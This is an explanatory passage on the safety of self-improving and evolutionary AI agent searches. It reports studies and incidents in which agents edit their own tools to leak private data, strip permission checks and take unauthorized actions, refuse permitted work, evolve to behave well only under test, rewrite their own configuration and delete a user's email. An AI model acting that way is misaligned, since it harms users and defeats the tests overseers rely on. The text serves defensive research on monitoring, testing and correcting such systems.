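An unscored trait, such as the share of papers a reviewer accepts, can swing between generations. According to the agents' own notes from one run, one generation of the paper reviewer accepted 53% of papers and was 61% accurate. Two generations later, the reviewer accepted 94% and was 52% accurate. The agents called this an overcorrection because accuracy had fallen. A similar swing that left accuracy unchanged would not have affected selection.

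The robot task is a real example of a search whose products shape another agent's goals. The hyperagent writes a reward function, reinforcement learning trains a four-legged robot on it, and the hyperagent's score depends on what the robot does. The hyperagents evolved on a task that scored walking forward and had to write a new reward for the final test, which measured the height of the robot's body. Rewarding height directly scored 0.348, less than the hyperagents' 0.372. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted DGM often wrote ones that left it standing tall. These results agree with the earlier finding that the best reward for a limited learner may differ from the score. The robot also learned from a reward no person had written, and a score for height would not reflect any wear on its legs from jumping.

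### Agents that update themselves between tasks

A self-editing agent can become less safe even if nobody attacks it and every edit looks useful. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SEABENCH* with a simulated personal assistant that has access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. A single agent revises itself after feedback and keeps the revisions, while its language model's weights stay fixed. The experiment therefore shows what inherited changes can do without selection among competing candidates.

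In each of the 48 task sequences, the agent can change one thing: its standing instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools and skills. It first does five ordinary tasks, during which it can update itself. The researchers then switch updating off and give it five safety tests, such as whether it passes on private information or acts without permission. A copy that never updated itself takes the same tests. The researchers run the sequences with three language models, for 720 safety tests in all.

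The agents that had updated themselves completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. They also failed 316 of the 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the copies failed none. But the researchers had searched for this difference by starting with tests that the unchanged agent passed and having a language model revise each one up to five times to find a version that only the updated agent would fail.

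Counting every version of the tasks that the search tried gives a fairer comparison. The updated agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones in 833 (24%). These tasks still came from a search for failures, so the rates are not estimates of how often assistants fail in ordinary use. But the increase of about a third is good evidence that updating can make an agent less safe.

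Changes to tools and skills caused the most failures, in 55.8% of the final tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent rewrote a tool that hid sensitive details by default so that it hid them only on request. Faults like this are hard to spot from the agent's reasoning. A monitor that read one model's reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures from changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those from changed tools, because the agent could reason normally and then call a faulty tool.

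### Old scores and new conditions

A program can also become unsafe because its surroundings change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit programs that must check for permission before they act. The models tried to make the programs cheaper to run, and every program had to pass a full set of tests. A program can save money by storing the result of a permission check and repeating the check only when a local version number changes. This change passed all the original tests.

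After four generations, the researchers introduced a new kind of permission that someone could revoke elsewhere without changing the local number. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 then took unauthorized actions. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. All the original programs, which checked permission every time, also remained correct. Optimization had removed this safeguard when the tests could not yet show its value.

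The researchers then asked whether a search would recover. They combined OpenEvolve's controller and database with the DGM's code for choosing parents and updating the archive, and ran 48 histories in which the same kind of change occurred after eight rounds. When the program chose the best candidate by its recorded score, it kept an unsafe one up to round 100 in 22 histories, although each of those archives contained a correct alternative. The unsafe programs had received their high scores before the rules changed, and nobody had tested them again.

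Retesting the archive to refresh its scores solved most of the problem. In a comparison with equal numbers of edits, none of the 48 programs selected after retesting was unsafe on the main tests. On new combinations of events, 3 were unsafe, compared with 25 without retesting. All 22 persistent failures came from programs edited by one language model, and the tasks were small and artificial, so the experiment shows how old scores can preserve a fault but not how common this is.

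The same thing could happen to the maze agents if the designer moved the marked squares. An agent that had memorized safe routes would keep its high score in the archive and might rank above one that looked for marked squares.

The choice of which programs to retest also matters. In a further comparison over 72 histories, retesting only the parents left 22 unsafe programs in use at the end. Retesting only the programs about to run left none that were unsafe on the main tests and 2 that were unsafe on the new combinations. A safe program can descend from an unsafe one, so the check just before use matters more than retesting the parents.

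A search can also detect a fault and leave it in place, if it keeps the current program whenever all proposed replacements fail. This rule left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases where the current program and both replacements failed. Returning to a program that passes the current tests avoids this. Repairs also worked better when they started from the original correct version. After six generations, editing the current version left 14 of 42 failed programs unsafe, while editing the original left 1 of the same 42.

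### What stays outside the agent's reach

The systems in this section draw the line between the agent and its supervision in different places.

| System | What the agents can change | Choice of parents | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Their own prompts, tools and workflow | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the improvement procedure | Fixed in the main experiments | Fixed, with the final test tasks withheld |
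| Optimizer search of Yu and colleagues | The optimizer's code and the agents' own instructions | Fixed | Test procedure is among the editable files |
| EvoTrias | The candidate program | Made by a separate program | Private |

The evaluator is the most important part to protect, since an agent that can change it can give itself any score. Letting agents read it carries a smaller risk. Ai and colleagues ran three systems on a signal-filtering task with the evaluator's source code either visible or hidden. Seeing the code raised the score by 0.093 on average on the original test signals, but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signal. One system gained 0.066 on the new signals, and the other two lost 0.020 each.

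An agent can learn useful things from an evaluator, such as what counts as a good filter. EvoTrias shows the agent the objective and the constraints but hides the test cases. It tells the agent not to read the evaluator, blocks attempts to do so, and runs the evaluator as a separate service where possible.

The DGM's false perfect score shows that the evaluator's evidence needs the same protection as its code. The sandbox, the sealed environment where the agent runs, should record which tools the agent used, so that no edit to the agent can alter the record. EvoTrias applies this principle to scheduling. Its surrounding software records when each task starts and stops, so the search does not rely on the agents' reports. The simulator should likewise count the crossings in the maze.

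An agent that could change how parents are chosen could spread without a good score. In an archive of 100 agents with equal weights, an agent that edited its own weight to be ten times larger would immediately supply about 9% of the parents instead of 1%. If its offspring inherited the edit, the lineage would supply about half of all parents after ten offspring. This would bring the search closer to the ecosystem scenario, even though a program would still formally control every copy. The archive needs similar protection. Agents can learn from reading earlier results, as the hyperagents did, but they should not be able to alter scores or delete rivals.

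Restricted permissions limit the damage when other protections fail. Both the DGM and the hyperagents ran in sandboxes with time limits and little or no internet access. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that such safeguards may become strained or infeasible as self-improving systems grow more capable.

Keeping parts of the loop fixed may limit how far a system can improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their work, and report preliminary results in which the search also improved its own way of choosing parents. But giving the agent more control doesn't always help. Ai and colleagues compared EvoTrias with a version in which the coding agent also chose the parents, the lessons to record and when to change direction. The average score on the signal-filtering task fell from 0.760 to 0.639, and runs on the two tasks they tried used 19% to 28% more tokens (the units of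 text that a language model processes). For program search of this kind, at least, control over the search can stay outside the agent without hurting performance.

The protected parts still have to change when conditions do, as the outdated permission scores show, and someone outside the loop has to change them. Gong and colleagues warn that if a system automates this step by revising its evaluator using outputs the evaluator previously selected, each revision can reinforce the same blind spots. A maze designer who updates the tests should therefore include mazes that no agent in the archive has helped choose.

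## Testing candidates and correcting them

If every candidate must pass a safety test, only those that pass it reproduce, so after many generations every survivor descends from candidates that passed. The survivors may have inherited good behaviour or some other trait that helped their ancestors pass.

### When candidates evolve to pass the test

Lehman and colleagues describe how this happened in Avida, the world of self-copying programs. To study how the programs adapt to high mutation rates, Charles Ofria had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, ran the mutant alone in a test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. The system then deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

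Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment supplied the same inputs every time. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves on those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves faster than their ancestors outside it. A mutation that happened to halt copying on those inputs was enough, because the test removed the mutants without it, and no program needed to understand that it was being tested.

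Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary ones. This helped, but some programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Running the test five times would cut that chance to 3%, but a program that performed the tasks a tenth of the time would still pass all five runs 59% of the time. Repeating the test therefore favours programs that misbehave less often.

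The fix that finally worked tracked copying rates along each lineage and removed, in real time, any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Programs no longer benefited from behaving differently in a separate test. The maze designer could similarly count crossings in every ordinary run and remove an agent as soon as it crosses more marked squares than its ancestors did. This works for faults that a monitoring program can detect and that do little harm the first time. If a single failure would be a disaster, the designer still needs a test beforehand.

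### How escapees take over

A good test can fail over time. Suppose 10% of the maze agents have a bad goal, and a test catches 95% of these and passes all the good ones. Of every 1,000 agents, 900 good ones and 5 bad ones pass, so about 0.6% of the remaining agents are bad.

What happens next depends on why the test missed those five. If they passed by luck, their offspring face the same 95% chance of removal, and the bad goal soon disappears. But if they passed because of an inherited trait, such as avoiding marked squares only in mazes that look like the test mazes, their offspring pass too. Suppose these agents also have 20% higher fitness, perhaps because they take shortcuts across marked squares elsewhere. The ratio of bad agents to good ones starts at 5/900 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation.

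| Generations of the same test | Agents with the bad goal | Agents failing the same test | Agents failing a fresh test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 0% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 17.6% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 30 | 56.9% | 0% | 54.0% |

The last column assumes a new test that also catches 95% of bad agents, but whose misses are independent of the original test's. After 30 generations, the original test flags no agents, even though most of them have the bad goal.

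The main argument for keeping some tests out of selection is that once a test is used to choose parents, selection begins to favour agents that pass it for the wrong reasons. A held-out test of 100 agents in generation 10 has a 96% chance of finding at least one bad agent, while bad agents are still rare. If the designer then uses that test for selection, they need another one. It makes sense to prepare several batches of held-out mazes in advance, ideally made by different people, and to use each only a few times.

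A held-out test, like a separate judge, loses value if the designer keeps restarting the search until a product passes. Suppose 95 of every 100 runs produce a corner-runner, and the test misses 5% of corner-runners. For every five good products that pass, nearly five corner-runners also pass, so a product that passes has a 49% chance of being a corner-runner. The designer should therefore record how many products failed before one passed, because a long series of failures makes the pass less convincing.

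### What a clean record proves

Suppose a maze agent runs through 300 fresh mazes without crossing a marked square. If its true chance of a crossing is *p* per maze, a record this clean has probability

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

For *p* = 1%, that is 4.9%, so an agent that fails in one maze out of a hundred could still produce the record by luck. In general, after *n* independent trials without a failure, we can rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

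The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the situations where people will use the agent. If the 300 runs took place in only ten different mazes, and the agent does the same thing every time in a given maze, the runs count as only ten trials. The agent's failure rate could then be as high as 26%.

The rule also assumes that the designer chose the agent before seeing the results. If 100 agents each fail in 1% of mazes, about five will complete 300 mazes without a failure. A designer who picks one of those five has selected for luck and should test that agent again in new mazes before relying on the result.

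### Certificates that expire

Even a sound test covers only what the designer tested, and an open-ended search keeps producing new things. Sheth and colleagues express this formally. Let *h*(*A*) be the harm a product *A* would do, and let M_t stand for what an observer has learned from all the products up to time *t*. The observer's estimate of the risk is

R_t(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | M_t]

and a product is acceptably safe if this is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails over time if there are later moments *t* < *t*′ < *t*\* such that

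R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε  and  R_t(A_t\*) > ε

The condition holds when one product is safe enough and a later one is not. Sheth and colleagues give a corresponding condition for alignment that replaces harm with a measure of how far a product departs from human values.

Suppose the threshold is one crossing per 100 mazes. An agent from generation 100 might cross a marked square once in 200 mazes, while its descendant in generation 200 does so three times in 100. The certificate for the first agent is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the second. The condition uses what the observer knows at time *t* to assess both products, so it covers later products that already look too risky. It doesn't cover a worse problem, which is a product that looks safe at time *t* and turns out to be harmful.

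The formula also does not show how soon a certificate will fail. A designer can estimate this by measuring how often offspring lose a good habit. If one in 1,000 offspring loses it in each generation and selection is neutral, about 10% of lineages will have lost it after 100 generations. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much successive products may differ, which should make such estimates more reliable. They also recommend evaluating the system continuously, using monitors that need little compute to check every product and pass doubtful cases to more capable monitors.

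A certificate can expire even if the search has ended, because some products change after release. Sheth and colleagues cite two reports about OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user. In one, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. In the other, the software that condenses the agent's working memory dropped an instruction to ask first, and the agent began deleting a user's email. A certificate for such an agent should specify the exact versions of its code, instructions and memory, and lapse when any of them changes.

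### Replaying the search

When a test reveals a fault, the designer needs to know whether the search was likely to produce it or it was a fluke. With the split runs that Ecoffet and colleagues suggest, the designer can estimate the fault's probability from a given starting point by measuring the fraction of copies that end with it.

Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, did this for an ability instead of a fault. Their Avida programs followed a path by responding to signals, but the signals for "left" and "right" were random numbers that differed for each program, so the best strategy was to learn their meaning during life. Programs evolved and kept this ability in only 16 of 200 runs, each lasting about 3,600 generations. In 140 of the other runs, they settled on guessing and correcting their mistakes.

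Ferguson and Ofria then took four successful lineages and restarted evolution from ancestors along each one, 50 times per ancestor. In one lineage, the chance of evolving learning stayed at around 8% for a long time, then rose to 20% at step 400, 44% at step 450 and 84% at step 500. Learning appeared only at step 537, after it had been the likely outcome for some time, and nothing in the programs' behaviour had shown that it was likely. Some single mutations raised the chance sharply, but Ferguson and Ofria found no obvious way to recognize them as they arose.

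Bacteria show a similar pattern. In Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli*, one population unexpectedly evolved the ability to digest citrate. As Ferguson and Ofria recount, Zachary Blount and colleagues revived frozen samples of its ancestors and let them evolve again. Populations from early samples never regained the ability, but some from later samples did. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) explains why evolution sometimes repeats itself and sometimes doesn't. Selection may repeatedly produce the same few good solutions, but the result may also depend on chance events, such as the order in which mutations appear.

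The estimate depends on how the designer restarts the search. *Summarizing Populations*, by Escondo and Ferguson, compared several methods in a simple simulation with populations of 1,000 strings of 20 bits. Compared with restarting from the whole population, restarting from copies of the most common string underestimated the chance of reaching the best possible string. Restarting from an ancestor of the eventual winner overestimated it, because this fills the population with copies of an ancestor that may originally have been rare. Ferguson and Ofria restarted from ancestors, so their percentages are probably too high, although the sudden rise is too large to dismiss. Although biologists cannot copy a whole population exactly, a maze designer can do so by saving the entire archive.

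The number of copies matters too. If ten copies of a maze search all end with careful agents, the chance of a careless outcome could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as for ten clean trials.

### Looking inside evolved designs

Since behaviour in tests can mislead, designers also want to inspect how a product works. If it is a short program, they can read it. Neural networks are harder to understand, and Ecoffet and colleagues expect open-ended search to make them harder still. Most methods for interpreting networks need manual analysis and suit particular architectures, whereas a search may produce new ones. Ecoffet and colleagues compare interpreting these networks to neuroscience, which has not yet reverse-engineered the brain.

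Some evidence points the other way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examined networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by turning each pixel's position into a colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation, following whatever they found interesting. Evolution changed the networks' weights and wiring without using gradients.

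Kumar and colleagues took a network that drew a skull and converted it into an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures were practically identical. Each network's only input is a position, so the activity of each neuron can also be displayed as a picture, and the two networks can be compared in full.

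In the evolved network, the skull's left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted. Changing certain individual weights opened the mouth or made one eye wink and left the rest of the skull intact. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and changing any weight distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's organization "unified" and "factored", because it represents each regularity once and keeps different features separate. They call the trained network's organization "fractured" and "entangled". Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

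A maze agent organized like the evolved skull network would be easier to inspect and correct. But Kumar and colleagues point out that the pictures are a toy problem, and they don't claim that Picbreeder's search is better in general. They also expect evolutionary algorithms that optimize for a single fixed objective, as the simplest maze search does, to produce fractured networks.

Later work suggests that the absence of gradients is at most part of the explanation. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of an evolved network but retrained its weights by gradient descent. The result was partly organized, with many symmetrical features. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others. To score the networks, they changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to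 check whether the picture still showed the same object. It still did for 18% to 28% of the weights in the best pruned networks, depending on the picture, and for 57% to 86% in the evolved ones. Other pruning methods scored zero, and scores depended strongly on the number of layers. The right wiring and depth therefore help gradient descent considerably, but they didn't close the gap with the evolved networks.

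*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes two of Kumar's co-authors, changes the training instead. A second network learns to compress the first network's internal activity, and the first is trained to do its task while keeping that activity easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular features than one trained normally. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that open-ended search may not be necessary for good organization.

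Who does the selecting also seems to matter. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the parents. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but its parts did not correspond to features such as a mouth or an eye opening and closing. This comparison covers only a single network.

None of these studies looked for goals. A preference for corners is harder to recognize than a weight that opens a mouth in a picture, because the preference shows only in what an agent does across many mazes. For now, inspection is best used to suggest new tests. If part of a maze network responds to the top-right corner whether or not there is cheese in it, the designer can test the agent in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

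### Breeding further and retraining

One way for the designer to correct a fault is to keep breeding, as people did with dogs and the tame foxes. Ecoffet and colleagues also mention "killer bees", which resulted from an attempt to increase honey production. The bees show that further breeding works only while the breeder controls which animals reproduce.

For a maze population, the counterpart of docility might be stopping when the designer gives a signal. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agents in the archive already do this, and the designer breeds only from them. If stopping is unrelated to skill, the best cheese collector among the 50 will be about 2.2 standard deviations above average, while the best of all 1,000 will be about 3.2 above. The designer loses some performance at first but can breed it back. The signal should come at unpredictable moments in ordinary runs. If it comes only in a special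 test, the search may produce agents that stop only there, as Ofria's programs did.

Past selection may make such a correction harder. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami moved copies of adapted digital populations into new environments. The populations' history influenced their fitness more when the new environment resembled the old one, and new adaptation mattered more when it didn't. Although the study measured fitness and not goals, it suggests that agents' old habits may persist if a designer moves the cheese only slightly.

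If the search produces a differentiable network, the designer can also fine-tune it. This risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on one thing damages what the network already does well. For example, a corner-runner that learns to seek cheese might stop avoiding marked squares.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether networks bred on Picbreeder suffer less from this. They retrained each network on only part of its picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth, first towards a version with the mouth open and then back to the original, and repeated this 30 times. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while a gradient-trained network that had started with the same picture gradually corrupted it. The retraining used gradient descent in both cases, so the difference came from how the networks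 were organized at the start.

The advantage disappeared when the change didn't suit that organization. When Lehman and Stanley trained the networks to draw an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, all of them forgot a great deal. Adding spare neurons to an evolved network also made it forget more. In a simpler experiment, they built networks by hand to compute the absolute value of a number, then retrained them to produce a different slope. These networks forgot noticeably when the slope changed in one jump, but forgot less when it changed in five or more small steps. Small steps did not help networks that gradient descent had trained from scratch.

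For a maze agent, this suggests moving the cheese away from the corner a few squares at a time. The agent's organization may not protect its other habits, so the retraining mazes should include marked squares, and the designer should repeat all the earlier tests afterwards.

Retraining one agent doesn't correct its relatives. The archive still contains the original version and its offspring, which can keep reproducing. The designer can replace the original with the retrained network, so that future offspring inherit the new weights. But in a search where a genome builds each network, retraining leaves the genome unchanged, and every new agent it builds will have the original fault. The designer then has to select different genomes or retrain every agent before use.

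### Tracing a fault through a lineage

Gong and colleagues propose assessing self-improving systems at four levels: the current version, each accepted change, the whole sequence of changes, and everything that descends from them. They give the example of a coding agent that finds a way round a permission check and saves it as a reusable skill. The agent uses the skill in later tasks, and a new model trained on records of those tasks may learn the same shortcut. Deleting the skill after that training doesn't correct the new model.

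To trace such a fault, the designer should store each candidate's parents, the change that produced it, its scores, the versions of the mazes and the evaluator, and anything else it received, such as notes from earlier agents. A million copies of the 3.5-million-parameter maze network would fill about 14 terabytes, but the program needs much less space if it makes each mutation from a random seed. It can then store only the seed and rebuild any network from its ancestors. When a language model writes the changes, the program has to save the edits themselves, because the model may not produce the same edit twice.

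Sheth and colleagues warn that open-ended systems are hard to reproduce. Complete records help the designer reproduce a system in a closed simulation, but they help less when agents have interacted with people or the internet, because the designer cannot recreate those interactions.

With such records, the designer can respond to a fault in six steps.

1. Stop reproduction and withdraw the faulty product, but keep a copy to study.
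2. Find where the fault began. If it persists once it has appeared, about ten rounds of testing are enough for a lineage of 1,000 generations. The designer tests the middle ancestor, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on.
3. Test the other descendants of the first faulty ancestor. When each candidate has two parents, one ancestor can have descendants throughout a population of 1,000 after about ten generations, though many of them may not have inherited the fault.
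4. Replay the search from several earlier points and choose one from which the fault seldom returns.
5. Change the selection criterion or the mazes before restarting, because the old ones allowed the fault to spread.
6. Add the mazes that revealed the fault to the selection process, and make new held-out mazes to replace them.

Step 4 matters because a search restarted from the last version without the fault may evolve the fault again. Suppose the ability in Ferguson and Ofria's lineage had been a fault. It first appeared at step 537, so a designer might have gone back to step 500, where no test of behaviour would have found it. From there it evolved again in 84% of the replays. Going back to before step 400 would have reduced that to around 8%, but would also have discarded more of the search's progress.

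Rolling back the archive does not affect copies that have already left it. Before the company releases a product, it also needs to set up a way to find and disable every copy in use.
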